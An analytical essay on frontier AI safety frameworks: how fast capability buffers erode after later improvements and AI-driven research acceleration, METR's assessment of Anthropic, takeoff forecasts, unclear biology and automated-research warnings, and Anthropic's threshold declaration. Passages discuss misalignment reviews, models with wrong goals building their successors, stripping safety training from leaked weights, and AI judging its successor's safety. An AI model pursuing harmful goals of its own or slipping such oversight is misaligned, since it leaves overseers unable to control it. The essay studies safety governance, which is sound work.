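Suppose a company with Anthropic's 2023 buffer of 6× has a model that passes its test just below the warning threshold, and someone later finds an improvement worth 5× the compute. That leaves the model only 1.2× below the dangerous level. If effective compute grows 12× a year, the company will use up the remaining buffer in less than four weeks.

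In the worst case, a company that tests after every 4× increase releases a model with only 1.5× of the buffer left. A 5× gain then puts the model at more than three times the dangerous level. The company has no lead time, because the improvement works immediately on a model people are already using.

Anthropic estimates that improvements made after the main training run amount to a 3× gain per year. At that rate, a 5× gain is only about a year and a half of progress. But a company could see a smooth average rate of improvement and then get the whole 5× gain in one day.

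To absorb a later gain, the buffer has to be larger than the test interval multiplied by the gain. With a 4× interval, a gain of 5 requires a buffer of more than 20×, and a gain of 20 requires more than 80×. If the company also needs six months to respond while effective compute grows 12× a year, a gain of 5 requires about 69×, compared with 14× if nobody finds any improvement.

### Testing harder, testing again and restricting access

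The most direct reply is that testers should try as hard as an attacker would. Later surprises are then smaller, because the test results already include the gains from the techniques that testers used. Anthropic's 2025 policy required evidence that researchers couldn't get dangerous help from a model even with the fine-tuning, agent software and expert prompting available to a realistic attacker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes a vaguer promise of strong elicitation, in a framework that lists suitable techniques but doesn't connect them to what attackers could do.

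A company can also leave a margin for undiscovered improvements. In 2025 Anthropic included some "headroom" in case someone stole a model or modified it in the months after testing, though it called these effects very difficult to estimate. Davidson and colleagues suggested counting a task as passed at a lower success rate, or requiring fewer passes to trigger safeguards. At the buffer sizes above, though, tests that easy to pass could set off many false alarms.

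Retesting catches improvements that the margin didn't allow for. Anthropic's six-month schedule covered existing models as well as new ones. But if someone finds a large improvement the day after a test, the company may not notice until the next test. The company also has to keep testing old models for as long as people use them, which becomes a lot of work if it releases a new model every three months.

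In 2023 Anthropic planned what to do if it found it had underestimated a model already in use. It would stop offering the model to new customers, check whether existing uses were dangerous, and quickly add safeguards if they were. It didn't expect to have to withdraw many models, because the buffer would usually keep them below the dangerous level, but a 5× gain could easily make that expectation wrong.

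Restricting access is the most useful of these replies because it still works after a sudden gain has surprised everyone. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can watch for dangerous uses, block certain answers, turn off fine-tuning or withdraw the model. It could do some of this within hours, while building a new safeguard can take months. This makes the lack of lead time much less serious, as long as the company notices the problem before someone exploits it.

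### Weights that a company can't take back

None of this works on copies of a model that other people already have. If a company publishes a model's weights, or a thief copies them, anyone with a copy can run it on their own computers, where the company can't monitor it or switch it off. Stronger tests might have led the company not to publish the weights, and a later test might show that the model has become dangerous, but no test can recover the copies. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for deleting a model's weights if the company couldn't secure them any other way, which would prevent later theft but wouldn't remove copies that had already been stolen.

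Anyone who has the weights can also remove the model's safety training. In 2023, Anthropic thought this would almost certainly cost less than 1% of the original training, so it doubted that a model with dangerous abilities could ever pass its misuse tests if it planned to publish the weights.

A larger margin helps only for a while. If improvements after training are worth 3× a year, they use up a 6× margin in about 20 months and a 20× margin in less than three years, even if nobody trains the model any further. Progress on one old model may well be slower than that, because Davidson and colleagues suspected that each extra technique would add less than the one before, and larger models often benefit more than smaller ones. Some published models may never become dangerous, but the company has to decide whether to publish before it knows which ones.

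The danger can also shrink if defenses improve. Anthropic said in 2023 that a model might later need weaker safeguards if society became better protected against the threat. Once a model's weights are out of the developer's control, better defenses are the only safeguard anyone can still add, and the developer usually isn't the one that has to build them.

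## AI research done by AI and the shrinking time to respond

If effective compute grows 12× a year, a 6× safety buffer lasts almost nine months. It will last just as long next year if the growth rate stays the same. But AI systems now do part of the work of developing AI. If each model helps its developer build the next one sooner, the same buffer will run out faster with each generation.

### The feedback loop

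Developers can get more capability from the same chips by improving their software, which here means algorithms, training methods and data. Better software gives them better models, and better models can do more of the research that improves the software. Economists often describe this kind of process with an equation:

*dA/dt = k R^a A^(1−b)*

A is the level of the software, R is the amount of research effort, and k is a constant. The exponent *a* measures how much extra effort helps. If *a* is 0.6, doubling the effort makes software improve only about 1.5 times as fast, partly because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent *b* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If *b* is 0.4, each time the software level doubles, the percentage growth from a given amount of effort falls by about a quarter.

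While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does it, R rises with A, because software that is twice as good lets the same chips do twice as much research. Putting A in place of R gives:

*percentage growth rate of A = k A^(a−b)*

If a/b is greater than 1, growth speeds up as the software improves. If it equals 1, growth continues at a steady percentage rate. If it is less than 1, growth slows down even though AI is doing all the research, because ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

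With a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 and the growth rate is proportional to A^0.2. Each doubling then takes 2^−0.2, or about 0.87, of the time of the last. This is a mild speedup at first. Suppose the first doubling takes six months, and a company relies on a 6× buffer measured in software alone:

| Doublings so far | Months since the start | Next doubling takes | A 6× buffer lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
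| 0 | 0 | 6 months | 14 months |
| 5 | 23 | 3 months | 7 months |
| 10 | 35 | 1.5 months | 3.5 months |
| 15 | 41 | 3 weeks | 1.7 months |
| 20 | 43 | 11 days | 4 weeks |

A company that takes 13 months to rewrite its framework would at first finish a month before the danger arrived. If it started the rewrite two years later, it would finish six months too late. After about three and a half years, even a one-month amendment would take too long. If growth keeps speeding up in this way, any fixed response time, however short, eventually becomes too long.

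Taken literally, the equation implies that software will become infinitely good in under four years. That can't happen, so something has to slow the process down. For a safety framework, it matters a great deal whether the slowdown comes before the buffer becomes too short to use.

### Estimating the ratio

Researchers can't observe a and b directly, but they can roughly estimate the ratio a/b from past progress. If software improved at a steady percentage rate while the research workforce grew, the extra effort must have exactly offset ideas getting harder to find. In that case, a/b equals the number of times software doubled for each doubling of research effort. For example, if software doubled three times while the workforce doubled twice, the ratio is 1.5.

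*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research institute Forethought, compared the rate of AI software improvement with the growth in research effort behind it, using the number of human researchers as a stand-in for effort. It found that software was probably improving faster than effort was growing, so the feedback loop of AI improving AI was probably strong enough to speed up on its own. The first systems able to fully automate AI development could then create dramatically more advanced ones within months, even without new chips.

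The weak point is the measurement of software progress. In *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. A much smaller error would reverse the conclusion. If software had improved only half as fast as people think, a ratio of 1.5 would become 0.75, and the loop would slow down.

Epoch AI also suspects that most software progress may come from better data. Many of the measured gains may come from a few methods that help more as training runs get larger. An AI researcher with a fixed supply of chips couldn't get such gains just by having more ideas.

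### Scarce computing power and slow training runs

The main argument against a runaway loop is that researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need computing power. Better software can provide more research labor, but it doesn't increase the supply of chips needed for those tests. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Under this formula, doubling labor without adding compute speeds up progress by less than 50%.

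The earlier example can turn out differently if research effort combines labor and compute in those proportions and the supply of chips is fixed. Effort then rises only as A^0.55, so the effective exponent falls from 0.6 to 0.33, which is less than b. Each doubling takes 5% longer than the last, and a buffer gradually gives more time instead of less.

The limit could be even tighter, because Greenblatt's formula assumes that enough extra labor can always make up for a shortage of compute. Researchers who already have more good ideas than they can test may gain almost nothing from additional ideas. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily labor can replace compute, using data from four leading developers. They found that it could do so readily in one version of their analysis, but not in another that accounted for the growing size of the best models.

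There are good replies. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. AI researchers might also choose better experiments, catch bugs before they waste a long run, or learn more from small models. But relying on small models works poorly if Epoch AI is right that important methods help most at large scale, since a small experiment could miss them.

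Companies can also use their growing revenue to buy more chips. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2× in 2024 and 4.7× in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8× in 2026. Leading developers can currently expand their compute faster than the world's total supply grows because others still use much of it. In *Frontier Labs Don't Use Most AI Compute*, Epoch AI expects that these developers' share may become much larger within a few years. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as chip production, but this limit may arrive too late to affect an acceleration in 2027.

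Training also takes time, so a researcher who has an idea quickly may still wait months for a new model that uses it. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, added training time to its forecasting model in August 2026. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this change lowered the forecast chance of a very fast takeoff.

Slow training runs leave more time between models to apply a safety framework, but they may also make the capability gap between models larger. Research can continue while a model trains, so the next run can include several months of improvements. If research is moving quickly, the new model could pass both the warning threshold and the dangerous level at once.

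### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI has started to speed up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent August 12 to October 29 at the company to find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speedup was due to AI.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's estimate in detail. The METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyze data.

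The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, Anthropic would make in one year about as much progress as it previously made in two.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the confidence interval covers only errors in each model's score, which leaves out some important uncertainty. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

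METR offered two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other developers do. The tests are also becoming less informative as the models approach perfect scores.

After considering the index and other evidence, most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and results that are easy to grade. The team was much less sure about messier work.

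Important evidence about the pace of progress came from models that Anthropic hadn't released. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by progress at the old speed. The unreleased models made a lasting speedup more plausible. Unlike a single jump, which uses up part of a buffer once, a lasting speedup also shortens every later warning. People outside Anthropic had little chance of telling which was happening.

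### How much of the speedup came from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it thought other factors had probably played a large role when progress first sped up in late 2025. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but was much less certain of the 80% figure.

Interviews helped explain how AI could have this effect. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much of the speedup came from AI.

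People were still directing the research. METR understood that AI couldn't yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, though Anthropic researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it might soon. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considered this finding significant despite the report's limitations.

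Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including key measurements of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

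The reason is understandable, since publishing a method for faster AI research could speed up everyone. But the public is left with a benchmark result compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly three times the old pace. METR's case for a doubling is stronger than the benchmark result alone, but outsiders have to trust METR's judgment.

There are some reasons to trust METR's work. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, and it disclosed possible conflicts of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

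The different estimates have very different consequences for lead time. If effective compute used to grow 12× a year and the speedup applies to it directly, a 6× buffer that once lasted 8.7 months would now last:

| Estimated speedup | Lead time |
|---|---|
| 1.1× (lowest of METR's alternative analyses) | 7.9 months |
| 1.4× (models from all developers) | 6.2 months |
| 1.9× (main estimate) | 4.6 months |
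| 2.9× (highest of METR's alternative analyses) | 3.0 months |

These figures are rough, but a company that needs five months to respond would be in time only under the first two estimates.

### Why doubled progress may need a tenfold speedup

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, researchers are probably working about ten times as fast with its help. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

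The first step separates software from training compute. Capability depends on both, and training compute hasn't grown any faster than before, so software has to provide all of the extra progress. Software must therefore be improving more than twice as fast as before. Cotra suggests about 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

Anthropic's 2024 growth estimates give a similar result. They amount to about 2.1 doublings a year from training compute and 3.1 from software, including improvements made after training. Doubling the overall pace means about 10.3 doublings a year. If training compute still provides only 2.1, software has to provide 8.2, about 2.7 times as many as before.

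Cotra widens the range to between two and three times because nobody knows exactly how large the speedup is or how much of it comes from AI.

The second step is to estimate how much extra labor this requires. Software progress depends on compute for experiments as well as labor. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labor, so doubling it takes four times as much labor and tripling it takes nine times as much. Using Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 instead of 0.5 would lower the required labor speedup from between four and nine times to about 3.5 to 7.4 times.

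The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find, since faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. Before AI helped much, companies kept progress steady by adding staff and compute. To sustain a doubled pace without adding compute faster, they need research labor to grow faster. Human staff is still growing at about the old rate, so the help from AI has to keep increasing. Cotra thinks the required speedup may be around ten times after several months of this, though it could be much more or less.

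Cotra compares a tenfold speedup in research to giving each researcher ten days of work for every day that passes outside. Giving each researcher ten assistants would usually achieve less, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. They have to coordinate, and some of their work overlaps.

### Is ten times believable?

Anthropic's staff have given similar estimates. In informal polls in October, they estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence because employees had voted with emoji reactions in Slack.

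Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they could without AI. By the second quarter, each engineer was producing eight times as much code a day, but Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain.

Greenblatt considered it very unlikely that the March figure meant a true fourfold speedup. As he described it in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a company would have to find its AI tools as useful as having every employee think, code and hold meetings four times as fast without any AI.

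METR researcher Kwa (2026) concluded from the increase in code that coding agents alone had probably made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. This assumes that the new code is as good and concise as the old code, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

A controlled METR study published in February 2026 found that AI gave a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. The models have improved a great deal since, but the difference between measured and self-reported speedups is still a reason to be careful with self-reports.

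A tenfold speedup would also require AI to help with at least 90% of a researcher's work. If AI made 90% of the work instantaneous and the other 10% took as long as before, the researcher would be ten times as fast. If AI sped up that 90% by less, it would have to help with more of the work. Researchers could avoid this limit by changing how they work, for example by testing many ideas instead of spending a long time choosing one, but they would still need enough compute to run the tests.

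Tadepalli's argument about research compute is the most serious challenge to Cotra's calculation. If AI makes researchers more productive, their company has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, so labor and compute might grow together. With Greenblatt's exponents, doubling both doubles software progress, so a speedup of two or three times would need only two or three times as much labor. This doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find.

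Tadepalli also splits the gain that METR attributes to AI between labor and compute. If labor accounts for 55% of it and compute for 45%, AI's direct share falls from 80% to 44%. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can use more compute for experiments without making its main training runs grow faster. But Tadepalli infers the increase in research compute from Anthropic's incentives, and getting that many chips may have been expensive or impossible.

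None of this changes how fast Anthropic's models are improving today, so the lead times in the table stay the same. Even if researchers worked ten times faster, the lead times wouldn't be ten times shorter, because they depend on how fast capabilities improve, and that rate has roughly doubled. The dispute is mainly about what happens next. If Cotra is right, AI may already be doing enough of the research for progress to keep accelerating on its own. She calculates that if the acceleration keeps compounding, it leads to superintelligence within a year. If Tadepalli is right, the pace depends more on how many chips the company can get, which is also why he favors regulating research compute.

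### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

METR's assessment changed many forecasts. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project had estimated when an *Automated Coder* would arrive, meaning an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Eli Lifland's median date was January 2030, and Daniel Kokotajlo's was November 2027.

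On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an even more demanding milestone, a *Superhuman AI Researcher*, would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point where a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

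These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. A company that delays a release may still be using the model internally for research, so a pause like Anthropic's in November doesn't necessarily count as a slowdown.

The forecasters calculated that METR's estimates implied a speedup of about 1.7 times from AI alone (1 plus 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is 1.72). In August, even with their most aggressive model, they had estimated a less than 4% chance of such a large speedup by November. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026.

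They then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

| Method | Predicted arrival | Time after the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7× speedup now | February 2027 | 3 months |
| Extending the improvement in models' research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 | 8–10 months |
| Extending how much research speedup each extra index point brings | July or December 2027 | 8–13 months |
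| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do | Late 2027 | About 1 year |
| Extending employees' estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 | About 19 months |

The full model, which includes the feedback loop, gives the earliest date. The date is later if the model must also match a speedup of only 1.2 times in May 2026, because fewer of the remaining runs have such fast growth. Most of the simpler methods leave out further acceleration, so their dates could be too late. The last method's date could be too early if employees overestimate how much AI helps them.

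Several of these methods use the same Anthropic data or METR's estimate, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The forecasters published quickly and warned that their modeling might contain mistakes. They also couldn't confidently explain why their August model had been so wrong.

A simple calculation from August shows how sensitive the forecast dates are to the assumed doubling time. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speedup of 20 times. The gain over normal speed therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. At five months per doubling, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. Staff surveys at Anthropic suggested a doubling time closer to three and a half months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027.

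### What the forecasts mean for response time

If the forecasts are right, a company has less time than many past safeguards and revisions took. Anthropic spent seven and a half months on its automated system for finding jailbreaks. A similar project started on November 10, 2026 would finish in late June 2027, after the earliest forecast date but just before the next ones. A 13-month rewrite started the same day would finish in December 2027. A project that took as long as the original ASL-3 safeguards would finish in July 2028, later than almost every date in the table.

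A Superhuman AI Researcher would make the feedback loop much stronger, though its arrival wouldn't necessarily be a catastrophe. The AI Futures Project doesn't think companies are on track to make such a system share their goals, and it expects a system with the wrong goals to be extremely dangerous if a company used it to build its successors. Safeguards would have to work before the system took over the research.

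Other forecasters expect more time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), AI researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Kokotajlo, who debated him, put the chance before 2029 at more than 50%, but both agreed that the gap between them wasn't huge and that the world needs a plan either way.

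Paul Christiano made the best-known case for gradual takeoff, but according to Mowshowitz, he now thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. He could still be right that less capable systems will come first, even if only by a few months.

### How the acceleration could level off

AI can permanently speed up research without making it accelerate forever. If Anthropic's research stays at twice its old pace, the company will have less time to respond than before, but that time won't keep shrinking. The company can then calculate a larger buffer once and use it for years.

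Progress could also return to its old speed. In the feedback model, a one-time boost to research effort makes software improve faster for a while, but the easy ideas run out sooner, so keeping the faster pace takes more and more effort. If models stop getting better at research, or people have to do the remaining work themselves, the acceleration will fade even if everyone keeps using the same AI tools. A shortage of research compute would have a similar effect.

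If the capability index keeps rising at about twice the old rate through 2027, AI is probably helping more and more with AI research. A slowdown that coincides with a chip shortage would support Tadepalli's view. Developers would have to include their unreleased models in these measurements, though, or outsiders could mistake a delay in releases for a slowdown in progress.

### Can safeguards speed up as well?

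AI could also help companies respond faster. The models that help a company run experiments can help it write monitoring software, search for jailbreaks and analyze test results. If safety work speeds up as much as capability research, having less time to respond needn't be a problem.

Some parts of a response are harder to speed up than others. Suppose a company has seven months of lead time and needs all seven to respond, with five for engineering and two for decisions and outside review. If the pace of progress doubles, the company has only three and a half months. If its engineers also work twice as fast, but decisions and review still take two months, the response takes four and a half months, which is too slow. If the engineers work ten times as fast, the response takes two and a half months, which is quick enough.

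If the pace of progress doubles again, the company has less than two months. It will be late even if AI does all the engineering instantly, because the decisions and the review still take two months. It could ask AI to do those as well, but it would then be relying on AI to judge whether the AI's own successor is safe.

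## Warnings too unclear to act on

The first sign of danger may appear long before people agree on what it means. A company with seven months of lead time can lose all of it arguing about whether the warning is real. Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons and for automated research show how long agreement can take.

### The grey zone

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 could help a beginner make a biological weapon, though it hadn't established that the model could. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic put a lot of effort into settling the question, and more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

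Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer make a good case that risk is low but cannot yet convince most people that risk is high. He thinks this zone may be vast and expects Anthropic to spend a long time in it.

The early frameworks didn't account for unclear warnings. METR's 2023 proposal let a company keep scaling if its competitors were rushing ahead, as long as it told its employees, its board and the government that AI systems, including its own, posed immediate catastrophic risks. A company with unclear evidence can't honestly say that. Karnofsky, who worked on the proposal, now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that companies would reach early enough to avoid serious risk, but late enough that a campaign for global action might succeed.

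Some responses need much more agreement than others. Anthropic could turn on its own filters once its leaders thought the evidence was good enough. Persuading governments or competitors takes evidence that convinces outsiders, so the lead time for those responses starts only when the grey zone ends. At growth of 12× a year, nine months in the grey zone would use up a 6× buffer.

### Why biology tests settle so little

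A test easy enough to catch every dangerous model will also catch some harmless ones.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. Every dangerous model would pass a certain test, but so would half of the harmless ones. If the model fails, the company can rule out danger. If it passes, the chance that it's dangerous rises only to 18%. Passing a second, independent test of the same kind raises it to 31%. Once every new model passes, the test is *saturated*, and a pass no longer changes the estimate.

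A more direct method is to give beginners an AI model and see whether they do better in a laboratory. Karnofsky mentioned a well-resourced randomized trial whose results weren't out yet, but he didn't name it. That same month, the research group Active Site published a trial that fits his description, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026).

Between June and August 2025, 153 beginners attempted laboratory tasks modeled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and 76 to use only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the main sequence of tasks.

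The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, which makes this result less reassuring than it looks. The biggest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made beginners about a quarter less likely to succeed or more than two and a half times as likely.

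So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. If 6% of beginners succeed without AI and 12% succeed with it, a trial needs roughly 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than four times as many as Active Site had.

The models had also changed by the time the results came out. Anthropic alone had released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 since the trial ended. If the trial had found the older models dangerous, the newer ones would probably have been dangerous too. A finding that the older models were harmless is much weaker evidence about their successors, so slow trials are more useful for showing that current models are dangerous than for showing that they are safe.

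Anthropic responded to the unclear warning, but not completely. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the filters introduced in May 2025 didn't run on contractors' chats until April 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and after finding it judged this risk to be greater than before, but still no higher than "low".

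### A threshold that is hard to measure

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is even harder to test. Under the July 2026 policy, a company crosses the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if it has "dramatic acceleration". The second condition is the one in dispute.

Anthropic counts acceleration as dramatic if "we observe or expect double the rate of progress" in AI capabilities overall. The rate must be double both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it sustained over at least three generations of models without that help. Automation must also plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

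Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, so someone has to estimate it, decide how much of the difference from actual progress came from automation rather than hiring or extra chips, and predict whether the trend will continue. Reasonable people can disagree at every step. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it can't yet give highly specific details of the tests that would show a threshold had been passed. It adds that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds might be sensible.

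Even a fairly good measurement can leave a company unsure for a year whether the pace of progress has doubled. Suppose the pace rises steadily, reaching twice its old level after a year, and keeps rising at the same rate. If the measurement could be wrong by 0.5 in either direction, the company can't rule out a doubling once the true pace reaches about 1.5×, and it can't be confident of one until about 2.5×, a year later. METR's range for Anthropic's speedup in October 2026, roughly 1.3 to 3 times, was wider than the range in this example.

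### From "very low" to a crossed threshold

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) published an outside review in May, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, and judged in the updated version that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported this conclusion.

By August, Anthropic rated the risk as low and reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version of the August report was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. Using numbers from the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup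 of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The judgments then came quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Who | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Anthropic, in its public Risk Report | Research is significantly faster, but not twice as fast |
| November 2 | Anthropic, in a stock-offering document | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR | The models of July 15 had plausibly crossed it |
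| November 6 | Cotra | It looks as if Anthropic has already crossed it |
| November 9 | Anthropic, in its safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model hasn't met it, though the assessment is uncertain |
| November 10 | Anthropic, in an amended stock-offering document | It has met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models |

Some of these judgments are compatible because they cover different things. METR assessed the models Anthropic had in July. Cotra compared the wording of the policy with METR's findings on progress up to October, without seeing the redacted evidence. Anthropic's November 9 statement was about one model, and its declaration the next day was about the direction of its research.

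The disagreement about July was real, though. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the July models hadn't crossed the threshold, even though METR considered it plausible that they had.

Warning thresholds are meant to be crossed while catastrophic risk is still low, and METR judged that it was still low in July. But if the July models did cross the threshold, Anthropic took almost four months to declare it. In that time, effective compute growing at twice the old rate of 12× a year would have increased about fivefold, using up most of a 6× buffer.

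When Anthropic finally made the declaration, it was still "evaluating the implications". The policy lists measures for this threshold, such as keeping detailed logs of AI development and having AI systems search them for security threats and worrying behavior by employees or models. But several of the other measures were already under way. Anthropic had started its moonshot security projects by April and in October had met its goal for finding jailbreaks, so the declaration itself didn't lead to a large new response.

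### Late and secret evidence

According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated by August, and the company was noticeably less confident in its "low" rating. Without useful tests, a company has to rely more on trends in how fast its models improve.

These trends show an acceleration late, because researchers have to make discoveries, use them to train a model, and test that model before any speedup appears in the scores. Anthropic warned investors on October 26 that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after the acceleration had happened. Zinner found that a week later the company added that this had happened before.

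Anthropic can avoid some of this delay by using forecasts, which the words "or expect" allow. But as Zinner points out, forecasts for future models were among the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. Anthropic also didn't tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. So outsiders can know that Anthropic has issued a warning without being able to judge how urgent it is.

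METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself. Its October review of a different part of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was narrower still, since it was based entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and METR didn't change its conclusions.

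That review dealt with the risk of models pursuing harmful goals of their own. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Reassurance based on limited capability gets weaker as models improve, even if nobody finds anything wrong with the models.

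### Judging itself before a stock sale

Anthropic made these judgments while preparing to sell shares to the public. A week after declaring the threshold met, it filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), in which the company and some existing shareholders offered 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each. The sale would raise about $58 billion to $64 billion, almost all of it for the company.

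It's hard to tell which way this influenced Anthropic. Investors might dislike a safety threshold that could lead to delays, but they might like a company that improves its products twice as fast. US law can also make a company liable for leaving important risks out of a stock-offering document. This may help explain why Anthropic announced the crossing in its stock-offering document, while Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page.

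Some evidence supports Karnofsky's hope that Risk Reports would be more honest once a bad finding no longer meant a pause. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong to be skeptical of the reports, because Anthropic had revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it didn't have to disclose. But the gap between the public and private wording in August suggests that outsiders still need to see the evidence themselves. In a later post, Mowshowitz recommended that Congress subpoena it.

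### Acting on weak evidence

An obvious reply is that precaution means acting before the evidence is conclusive. When a fire alarm goes off, people leave the building without waiting for proof of a fire. If a mistake could kill thousands of people, even an 18% chance of danger is a strong reason to act, and a company that demands compelling evidence wrongly puts the burden of proof on showing danger rather than safety.

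The ASL-3 activation shows that a developer can act on an unclear warning. Anthropic added the safeguards and kept selling the model, and it could keep running the filters for as long as the uncertainty lasted.

The main counterargument is that people stop listening to alarms that are usually false. In the earlier example, about four out of five models that passed the first test would be harmless. Karnofsky fears that if Anthropic paused on evidence like this, it would seem to be crying wolf. Competitors would gain ground, and the next warning might have less effect even if it were real.

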